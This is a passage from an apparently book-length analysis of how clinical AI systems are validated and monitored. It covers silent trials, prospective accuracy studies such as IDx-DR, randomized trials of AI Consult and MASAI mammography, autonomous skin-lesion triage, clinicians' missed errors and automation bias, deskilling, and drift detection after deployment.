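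Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three outside studies of the sepsis model and found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.65. Across nine hospitals in one of those studies, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) write in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the model's use of antibiotic orders as a predictor may partly explain this. A physician who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a model that reacts to the order can score well in evaluations while alerting staff to something they know.

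In 2022, Epic released a second version that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The table combines their results with those Patel and colleagues collected for Epic's other models.

| Epic model | AUROC reported by Epic | AUROC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
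| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis, version 2 | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 |

Even when a developer's AUROC holds up, a hospital can't just copy another hospital's settings. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with version 2, the University of Michigan needed to alert staff at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60%. Between 74% and 87% of the alerts at these thresholds were false.

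The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers excluded people who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught about 42% of all cases there, which is the figure someone relying on the alerts alone would need.

The performance of mammography software varies similarly. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies published from 2015 to 2025, reports an average AUROC of about 0.89, with a plausible range of 0.73 to 0.96 for a new screening program. A clinic can get that range from external studies, but it has to test the system on its own patients to find out where in the range it falls.

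### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases but nobody sees or acts on its output. This can reveal basic faults. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a test at a children's hospital in Toronto of a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which kidneys will need surgery. The model's AUROC fell from 0.90 on the original data to 0.50 in the silent trial, because it classed every kidney as needing surgery.

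The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and more often had problems in the right kidney. Adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was the file format. The model had been trained on JPEG images, and the new images were PNGs. Converting them brought the AUROC back to about 0.85, and after retraining the model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. The model's output did not affect any patient's care during this time.

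Kelly and colleagues also ran Google's mammography system silently, on 9,266 exams at 12 London sites in 2023. Within about two weeks they saw that, acting alone, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The system still ranked the exams as well as it had on the old data, but the team had set its threshold using exams from 2016, and it was no longer suitable. Raising the threshold reduced the recall rates to 6.7% and 10%, which at the second service was still nearly twice the readers' rate.

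The result of a silent trial can depend on how the right answer is defined. Mass General Brigham ran version 2 of Epic's sepsis model silently on 198,494 hospital visits before considering whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 under three established definitions of sepsis, and the number of patients with sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. Under the definition that gave 0.89, the AUROC fell to 0.75 when the researchers kept only scores from before a physician had ordered a lactate test, a common sign that the physician already suspected sepsis. A hospital should therefore choose its definition and error limits before the trial.

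Many silent trials don't include expert checking. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical scores, but far fewer checked the outputs against what was clinically true at the site. For prescription renewals, the sample that experts check should include requests on which the system and the physician agreed, since both may be wrong.

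*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a trial in which an NHS team hid an AI system's chest X-ray findings from clinicians. The team used the trial to choose the system's settings and to prepare the safety case that the DCB0160 standard requires.

Before a system acts alone, a silent trial comes closest to showing how often it would be wrong on the clinic's patients. The trial can't show what happens after the system acts, such as whether a pharmacy rejects its prescriptions or a patient misunderstands its message. Systems that interview patients are also hard to test this way, because a hidden system can't ask follow-up questions and has only the answers to whatever a nurse happened to ask.

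### IDx-DR and the bar fixed in advance

A prospective accuracy study enrolls patients to test a system and gives each of them an independent reference examination. IDx-DR, which the FDA authorized in 2018 to detect diabetic eye disease, was tested in one. High blood sugar can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, and early treatment prevents much of the vision loss.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* describes 900 people with diabetes and no history of diabetic retinopathy, enrolled at primary care clinics. After standardized training, operators at the clinics photographed each patient's eyes for the system. Certified photographers then took wider, three-dimensional photographs and a scan of the retina's layers, and a specialist reading center in Wisconsin graded them. These grades were the reference standard, so it drew on more information than the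 system had.

The investigators had fixed the endpoints beforehand: a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 82.5% for disease that was more than mild.

| | Bar | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |
| Patients the system could grade | – | 96.1% | 94.6–97.3% |

The last row matters because a system can improve its accuracy by giving no result for difficult images. Here about 4% of patients got no result, and a clinic has to arrange another examination for them.

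IDx-DR passed, but it missed roughly 25 of the 198 patients it was meant to find, or about one in eight. The confidence interval for its sensitivity also extends below 85%, so it would have failed under the rule proposed earlier for renewals, which requires the whole interval to be above the threshold. A looser rule is easier to defend for eye screening than for prescriptions because diabetic eye disease usually develops slowly, patients with a negative result are due another test in a year, and many people with diabetes otherwise get no eye examination.

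According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer of IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, and by contract accepts the liability that would normally fall on clinicians. Wide use is little evidence of accuracy, however. *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, a review, cites a Dutch study in which sensitivity was between 79% and 91%, depending on the grading standard. The lower figure would not have met the American sensitivity threshold.

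Later developers have followed a similar plan. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies that compared a competing system, AEYE-DS, with a reading center's experts. The studies included more than 1,200 patients in total.

These trials tested the software's own diagnosis, with no clinician correcting it, so they are direct evidence about unsupervised use. They don't show whether patients with a positive result went on to see a specialist, or kept their sight. Finding that out requires a study that follows patients, and a fair comparison usually requires assigning them at random.

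### Better care on paper, similar outcomes

Penda Health runs private primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often have no senior colleague to consult. Penda built AI Consult, a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that reads an officer's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes. The officer decides what to do, so the tool is A1 on Liu and Liu's scale.

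A first study of a generative AI decision support tool, in 2025, covered 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who rated the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested nearly the same tool in a randomized trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients.

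The officers with AI Consult again scored better on documented care, with reviewers more likely to rate their diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The result is compatible with a modest benefit or none.

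Several factors may explain why fewer errors did not clearly produce healthier patients. Only about 1 in 50 patients had a treatment failure, so there was little room to improve, and Penda already audited its clinicians' work. Two weeks may also have been too short for some benefits to appear. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a possible heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the defect, but the benefit of finding it may take years to appear.

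Reviewers found no serious harm caused by the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues warn that this does not prove equal safety, because the trial had no non-inferiority margin for safety set in advance. Detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients.

It is harder to work out what would have happened without the clinical officers. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and rated the advice in 42 of them as unsafe or inappropriate, at least to some degree. An officer could ignore that advice, whereas a system at A3 would have acted on it. But the officers also ignored good advice. They fully followed only 195 of the 1,000 alerts, and in 716 cases the panel judged their decision about whether to follow the advice to be unjustified. Acting alone, the software might have helped some patients whom the officers failed and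 harmed others whom they protected. The trial can't show which group is larger, because no patient received the tool's care without an officer.

### Mammograms: from one radiologist to none

European screening programs normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. To test whether AI could reduce that work, the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the software sent low-risk exams to one radiologist and high-risk exams to two, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In earlier results, the AI group had 29% more cancers detected and 44% less reading work, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

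Some of the extra cancers detected might never have caused harm, so finding more isn't always better. A stricter test is the number of interval cancers, which appear between screenings and are often aggressive. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

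The trial found 12% fewer interval cancers with AI-supported reading, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be chance. The upper end is just within the limit the team had set in advance, an increase of less than 20%. The trial therefore supports a weaker claim than the reduction presented in ecancer's press account, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). AI-supported reading also had higher sensitivity (80.5% against 73.8%) and the same specificity.

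This is strong evidence for using the software the way the trial used it. It doesn't justify removing the last radiologist, because at least one radiologist read every exam in the AI group. If the software rated a cancer as low risk, that radiologist could still spot it, and the case would count as a success in the trial. The radiologists could also dismiss false alarms, so the specificity depended on them as much as on the software. Gommers also told ecancer that the study does not support replacing health care professionals. The trial was also limited to one country, one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists.

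*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) describes a Spanish trial in which 31,301 women's exams went through two processes in parallel. In one, two radiologists read every exam without AI. In the other, the software cleared low-risk exams with no radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Because every woman also had the standard reading, the researchers could observe the software working unsupervised without relying on it.

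The partly automated process cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3. It also recalled 14.8% more women, so it failed the non-inferiority test for recalls.

Screening can find more cancers in total even when the software wrongly clears some. When Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing one of two NHS readers with Google's system, this arrangement found 231 cancers that the human readers had missed but missed 40 that they had found, 35 of them high-risk. The exchange looks favorable overall, though a hospital would still have to explain the missed cancers to the 40 women. Before letting software clear exams alone, a screening program should count the cancers among cleared exams separately and set a maximum for them.

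### Systems that already clear patients

Some developers have built software to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. The main decision is how sure it must be that an image is normal. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays, of which 400 are normal. These results are invented:

| Threshold | Normal images cleared | Abnormal images wrongly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 2 |
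| Loose | 250 | 12 |

The loose threshold saves two and a half times as much work but makes six times as many errors. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the 12 images show. Missing an old healed rib fracture hardly matters, but a small tumor could be fatal if nobody sees it for another year. A single sensitivity figure for "any abnormality" counts both misses equally, so the hospital needs graded limits here too.

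In England, software already discharges some patients referred for suspected skin cancer. The software, DERM, made by Skin Analytics, analyzes magnified smartphone photographs of a mole or other mark. If it finds several possible diagnoses, it reports the most serious. The hospital can have a clinician check its decisions or let it work without that check.

The case for automation rests on the large number of referrals and the small share that turn out to be cancer. According to NICE, which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use, NHS dermatologists receive about 1.2 million referrals a year, roughly 60% of them urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and only 6% of the urgent ones turn out to be cancer. But because so few of these patients have cancer, the error rate among those discharged looks small. Suppose a system detects 95% of cancers and discharges half of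 the people without cancer. Of 1,000 urgent referrals, it would discharge 473 people, 3 of them with cancer. Although 99.4% of its discharges would be correct, it would miss 3 of the 60 cancers, and this 5% miss rate is the figure to compare with dermatologists' own.

In its draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), NICE called for more research before the NHS used the DERM software. The final version, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), allows DERM to be used for adults within teledermatology services, where hospital specialists assess skin from photographs, while the NHS gathers more evidence. NICE reasoned that DERM may identify cancers about as accurately as dermatologists do and could spare many people without cancer a further review. The permission lasts three years, and a review in March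 2026 left the recommendations unchanged.

NICE recommends that a dermatologist review patients with the two darkest of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, according to *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS*, a commentary by Daly, the founder of Skin Analytics. The company's *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* explains that its platform passes these patients to a clinician whenever DERM would have discharged them, which affects about 2–4% of patients. In effect, the same software has A3 authority to discharge most patients and A2 for the rest. This requires few extra reviews and keeps people with darker skin from bearing the risk of discharge without human review while the evidence on them is incomplete.

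Skin Analytics says that no regulation prevents the use of DERM in primary care, and that it already runs services there. NICE's assessment covered only patients whom a primary care clinician had already referred to a hospital. Patients not yet assessed for referral are less likely to have cancer and may have different kinds of marks on their skin, so a primary care service needs its own silent trial and count of missed cancers.

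## Using clinicians' reviews as evidence

A system that does well in a silent trial usually starts work with a clinician checking every action. This protects patients and produces a track record that the clinic can use to decide whether the system may act alone. But the record contains only the errors that clinicians notice, and in experiments they have missed many.

### What a supervised period records

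For each renewal request, the clinic should record what the system proposed, whether the reviewer approved, edited or overrode the proposal, the reviewer's reason, and how long the review took. Without the reason, the clinic can't tell whether an edit reflects a physician's preference or a near miss. One physician might shorten a renewal from 90 days to 30 out of habit, while another does so because the system overlooked a rising potassium result.

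An override doesn't prove that the system was wrong, either. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, experts judged that most of the clinical officers' decisions about serious alerts were unjustified. Experts should therefore check a sample of the overrides as well as the approvals.

Records of use and time can show that a tool helps less than its users believe. In 2024, Garcia and colleagues studied 162 clinicians' use of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. The clinicians found the tool easy to use and good for their well-being, but they used only 20% of the drafts and spent as long as before on reading and writing, according to Physician's Weekly. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that editing a draft may take longer than writing the reply, based on a later analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians.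 When it does, busy physicians have a reason to send drafts without editing them.

What clinicians record also depends on whether they review an action before or after it takes effect. A later review can cover what happened next, such as whether the pharmacy rejected the prescription or the patient called with a problem. But reviewers may hesitate to fault a prescription that a patient has already collected. The safety of Utah's switch to later review depends partly on how many errors physicians notice in the first 250 requests.

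### Why a high agreement rate can mean little

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the reviewer accepts the system's decision. Suppose 950 of 1,000 renewal requests are safe and 50 are unsafe, and a perfect reviewer judges all of them. Tool A renews everything. Tool B stops 40 unsafe requests and 40 safe ones.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests stopped, of 50 | 0 | 40 |
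| Safe requests stopped, of 950 | 0 | 40 |
| Agreement with the reviewer | 95% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.59 |

Both tools agree with the reviewer 95% of the time, although Tool A catches nothing. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

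Chance agreement is how often the tool and the reviewer would agree if each kept the same approval rate but chose which requests to approve at random. Tool B approves 92% of requests and the reviewer approves 95%, so chance agreement is 0.92 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.05, or 0.878. Their observed agreement is 0.95, so Tool B's kappa is (0.95 − 0.878) ÷ (1 − 0.878), or 0.59. For Tool A, chance agreement equals the observed agreement of 0.95, so its kappa is zero.

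Kappa can identify a tool that approves everything, but it is a poor basis for setting a limit. It counts a needless referral and a missed pregnancy as equal disagreements. It also falls when unsafe requests are rare. If only 5 of the 1,000 requests were unsafe and Tool B kept the same sensitivity and specificity, its kappa would drop from 0.59 to 0.15. The clinic should report the number of unsafe requests stopped alongside kappa.

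Neither the agreement rate nor kappa helps if the tool influences the reviewer. A reviewer who accepts whatever Tool B proposes, including its 10 unsafe renewals, produces an agreement rate of 100% and a kappa of 1. Laws that require a person to sign off on insurance denials have the same problem.

A system that should fail the test can also pass because reviewers miss errors. The clinic's test allowed at most 12 serious errors in 4,000 cases. A system with a true rate of 0.9%, nearly twice the limit of 0.5%, would make about 36. If reviewers caught only a third of them, the clinic would record 12 and the system would pass.

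### How many errors reviewers catch

In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and edit them before "sending." The researchers had made sure that four drafts contained significant errors. On average, the physicians missed about two thirds of these, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

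Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports on 20 physicians who reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. One draft got a drug's name wrong, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, a third overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. Each error was missed by at least 13 of the physicians, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only one physician corrected all four drafts, but 90% of the physicians said they trusted the tool's performance.

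The simulation was small, and nobody's health depended on the replies, so the physicians may have read less carefully than usual. No group wrote replies from scratch, so the simulation can't show how many physicians would have missed the ketoacidosis on their own. But the task was probably easier than real work in one respect, because more than one draft in five contained an error, and people tend to become less watchful as errors become rarer.

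A randomized trial the same year tested whether training protects physicians from bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unchanged for half the physicians and put deliberate errors into three of the six for the other half. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

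Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those given some faulty advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with some faulty advice.

Automation bias probably explains much of the gap, but perhaps not all of it. A physician who rejected every faulty recommendation would still have had less help than one who received six good ones, and so might have scored lower. The trial shows that the quality of the advice affects trained physicians' decisions, but because no group worked without AI, it can't show how much worse physicians given faulty advice did than they would have done alone.

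Warnings can help physicians who use AI recommendations. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial in which 72 physicians with AI training judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Such a signal seems worth having in daily care, but it would be less useful against an error that all the models tend to make, because the light would then be green.

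### Advice that waits for a physician

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's test of g-AMIE, an AI system that takes a patient's history by text chat while a physician keeps control of the advice. A separate AI agent screens each reply and removes any individual medical advice. The system then writes a note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician later reads and edits the note, and either authorizes the message or arranges a follow-up. On Liu and Liu's scale, the advice stays at A2, although nobody approves the system's questions.

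The test used 60 invented cases played by actors. Early-career physicians formed one comparison group, and nurse practitioners and physician assistants formed another. Both groups had to follow the same unfamiliar rule against giving advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed all the notes without knowing who or what had written them.

The reviewing clinicians authorized g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases, the same share as for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. But an automated comparison with the known answers found that g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of cases, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The authorization rate alone would not have shown this difference.

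The reviewers' edits did not reliably improve g-AMIE's work. Independent physicians judged that the edits improved its diagnoses in about 7% of cases and worsened them in 22%. They also thought that the reviewers had failed to edit the patient's message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. However, the reviewers consistently corrected details that the system had invented, and their edits improved its recommendations for follow-up.

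Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing g-AMIE's work than a full text consultation took in an earlier study. Some of that saving may disappear in practice. The physicians found the long notes tiring to review, and they wanted to contact patients directly, which the test didn't allow. They also had no training in the task, and Vedadi and colleagues expect training would improve the results. Some of the apparently bad edits may just reflect disagreement between physicians about what a good note contains.

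A follow-up with real patients used much closer supervision. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), a related system interviewed 100 patients before urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. A physician watched every conversation live and had instructions to stop it if the patient was at risk of harm, became very distressed because of the AI or asked to end it. Afterward, the same physician corrected any errors with the patient. No conversation had to be stopped, though by the rule of three the true rate at which conversations need stopping could be as high as 3%. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded mental health complaints and patients known to be pregnant.

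The system's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, judging by patients' charts eight weeks later. But the clinicians who saw the patients had received that list before the appointment. If the list influenced what they wrote in the chart, it caused some of the agreement.

### Whether reviewers lose skill

Clinicians who rely on a system for months may become worse at the work they are supposed to check. If that happens, they will notice fewer errors, and the system will appear to improve.

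The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centers that began using AI to highlight growths in late 2021, on some days but not others. It compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which physicians found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. Each of the 19 physicians had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

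Several facts make it hard to read this as a loss of skill:

- Poland suspended its national screening program in January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on waiting lists. The four centers went from 795 examinations to 1,382, counting those with AI, so both the patients and the pace of work may have changed.
- Detection fell most at the centers that had started highest. Unusually high figures tend to fall on a second measurement even when nothing has changed.
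- The researchers had no data on how long physicians spent inspecting the bowel, so haste could explain some of the drop.
- Physicians found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at almost the same rate in both periods.

Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. The drop remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex, but their data give another reason to doubt that lost skill caused it. In the later period, the detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%. That difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, but a change in the patients would lower detection rates both with and without AI, whereas a loss of unaided skill should matter less when the software is on.

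A longer Japanese study suggests the opposite. Okumura and colleagues followed 53 physicians through 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that, in examinations without AI, physicians who had started with high detection rates kept improving, while those with low rates did not change significantly. A letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that physicians found more large adenomas without AI than with it, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that the software may draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones.

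Neither study randomly assigned physicians to use AI or not, so it remains unclear whether AI weakens physicians' unaided skill. A clinic can still check for a decline inexpensively by testing its reviewers on cases without the system before the supervised period starts, then repeating the test with similar cases every few months. The scores would also show whether the reviewers could take over the work again if the system were switched off.

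### Making reviews informative

The most direct way to remove the system's influence is to have reviewers decide before they see its output. In the clinic, a physician would read the request and the patient's record, choose to renew or refuse, and then see what the system proposed. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues used this order for 43 of 70 US physicians working on written cases. Because each physician's first answer was on record, the researchers could see what the AI changed. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

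The system must not see the physician's answer first either, because it may repeat that answer and a clinic could mistake the agreement for confirmation. In a sample from the same trial, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them first, compared with 3% when it had not.

Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's opinion may not be best for every patient. The 27 physicians who saw the AI's opinion at the start scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. A sensible compromise is to have reviewers decide first on a random tenth of requests (20 out of 200 a day) and to use whichever order works best for the rest.

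Some cases need a second reviewer because one physician's judgment is an unreliable reference. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* describes a study by Tse and colleagues in which two pediatricians assessed AI-drafted messages and a third resolved their differences. The third reviewer can't help with errors that both of the others missed, but the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many there are. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same. The second reviewer found half of the errors the first one found, so the second's 10 are probably about half of the total, which would be 20. Together they found 16, which leaves about 4 that both missed. If some errors are hard for everyone to see, the real number is higher.

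Planted errors can test the reviewers as well as the system, by directly measuring the share of errors they catch. Staff alter some of the system's sound proposals, for example by removing a warning about kidney function, and add them to the queue with the same safeguards as before. If reviewers catch 20 of 60 planted errors, their catch rate is about 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 23% to 46%. If the same reviewers recorded 12 serious errors in 4,000 real requests, the true number is probably between 26 and 53, or 0.65% to 1.3%, so the system has failed the test it seemed to pass. Allowing for chance variation in the 12 recorded errors would widen that range.

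The planted errors should be rare, since reviewers who see one every few minutes will be unusually alert. At a rate of 1 in 100 requests, a clinic with 200 requests a day would need 30 days to plant 60 errors. The clinic should tell reviewers that it plants errors, but not when. If knowing this makes them more careful, the clinic should keep planting errors for as long as it relies on their reviews.

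Reviewers also need to be free to find fault. Physicians paid by the developer have a reason to approve, and those paid per case have a reason to hurry. The clinic, or the state in a public pilot, should therefore pay reviewers by the hour. It also helps to hide from reviewers whether a person or a system made a decision, though this works imperfectly for written text. In a study by Kaur and colleagues, covered in the same review, health care professionals correctly identified 73% of AI-written messages.

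The clinic can set a minimum review time by timing a few careful physicians on typical requests. Nobody can check a medication list and two blood results in four seconds, so an approval that quick should not count as evidence. A minimum time doesn't guarantee that reviewers pay attention, but it helps the clinic estimate how much physician time reviews will take. At two minutes each, 200 renewals take 6 hours and 40 minutes of a physician's day. A clinic that can't spare that time should send fewer requests through the system during the supervised period instead of shortening each review.

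## Detecting failures once the system is in use

When the supervised period ends, the clinic no longer has reviewers' corrections, and its test results start to go out of date. A tool that made serious errors in 0.5% of renewals in March could make them in 2% by October, even if its code hasn't changed.

Drift is a change over time in patients, data, practice or software that alters how well a system performs. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) lists changes in clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs and health care infrastructure among the causes of drift. It adds that retrospective tests and static benchmarks were not designed to predict how a device behaves as conditions change.

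Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, distinguish covariate shift from concept drift. In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes but the right answer for each patient stays the same, as when a clinic takes over a practice with many older patients. In concept drift, the right answer changes. For example, the tool might keep renewing prescriptions for a common drug combination after a new safety warning means they should no longer be renewed. Covariate shift shows up in the tool's inputs, but concept drift can leave both inputs and outputs looking normal, so someone has to check whether the renewals themselves are appropriate.

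### Signals in the order they arrive

Suppose a group of clinics lets a tool send 2,000 renewals a day at A3. Signs of trouble would arrive in roughly this order:

| Signal | Example | Usual delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical faults | The link to the laboratory fails | Seconds to minutes | Wrong decisions by software that is running normally |
| Changes in inputs | Twice as many requests lack a potassium result | Hours to days | New errors on familiar kinds of request |
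| Changes in outputs and escalation rates | The tool passes 4% of requests to clinicians, down from 10% | About a day | Errors that leave the totals unchanged |
| Overrides and complaints | Pharmacists question more prescriptions | Days to weeks | Errors that nobody outside the tool notices |
| Audit results | Experts find serious errors in 2% of sampled renewals | Days to weeks | Very rare errors, and facts missing from the record |
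| Patient outcomes | More patients reach the hospital with high potassium | Weeks to years | Harm that looks like ordinary illness |

The early signals are easy to collect because software can do it, but they show only that something has changed. Even a technical fault can go unnoticed. If the laboratory link returns an empty result instead of an error message, the tool may treat the patient as having no abnormal results and carry on. The clinics should therefore count the results that arrive each hour.

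Watching every input would produce too many false alarms. If the clinics compared 50 inputs each day with last month's at the usual 5% significance level, chance alone would set off two or three alarms a day. It makes more sense to watch only the few inputs that a safe renewal depends on.

At this volume, the tool's outputs can reveal a large fault within a day. If the tool normally passes 10% of requests to clinicians, it should pass about 200 in every 2,000, and the number will rarely fall below 160 by chance. In the silent trial of Google's mammography system, the recall rate revealed an outdated threshold within about two weeks. But the tool may also pass on fewer requests for harmless reasons, such as healthier patients, and errors that cancel out don't show in the totals.

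A vendor may update the model while the clinics' data stay the same. Staff can detect this by running the same 200 stored requests every night and comparing the answers. Some of these requests should come in pairs that differ only in a detail that should not matter, such as the patient's name. The pairs test what Babic and colleagues call algorithmic stability, meaning that similar patients get similar outputs, which staff cannot check by looking at one patient.

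A patient who can't get tablets will call the clinic, but one who receives a renewal that the tool should have refused is usually satisfied, so more complaints tend to mean more needless refusals. Insurers get a stronger version of this signal from appeals. Overrides become scarcer at A3, because they come only from pharmacists who question a prescription and clinicians who happen to cancel one.

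Patient outcomes are the most important evidence of failure, but they take the longest to appear. Lisinopril may raise a patient's potassium within weeks, but a stroke from poorly controlled blood pressure may take years, and high potassium and strokes both have many other causes. Few products have published outcome results that a hospital could compare with its own. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for studies of every AI device that the FDA had cleared by December 2025 and found only three devices that had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

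### When the system changes the outcomes

Complete outcome data can still be misleading, because a system that changes treatment also changes outcomes. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients would deteriorate without extra care. A model flags 160 patients, including 80 of those 100. Staff give all 160 extra care, which prevents half of the 80 deteriorations.

| | Nobody acts on the flags | Staff act on the flags |
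|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 of 160 | 40 of 160 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 of 840 | 20 of 840 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 50% | 25% |

The model is as good as before, but its measured performance has dropped, and it would drop further if the treatment worked better. If the developer retrained the model on these records, the new version would give too little weight to the warning signs that led staff to act.

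The bias can also make a model look more accurate than it is. If the model predicts that a patient will soon die and staff withdraw treatment in response, the death makes the prediction look correct. When the tool stops a prescription renewal and a clinician switches the patient to another drug, nobody learns whether the renewal would have done harm.

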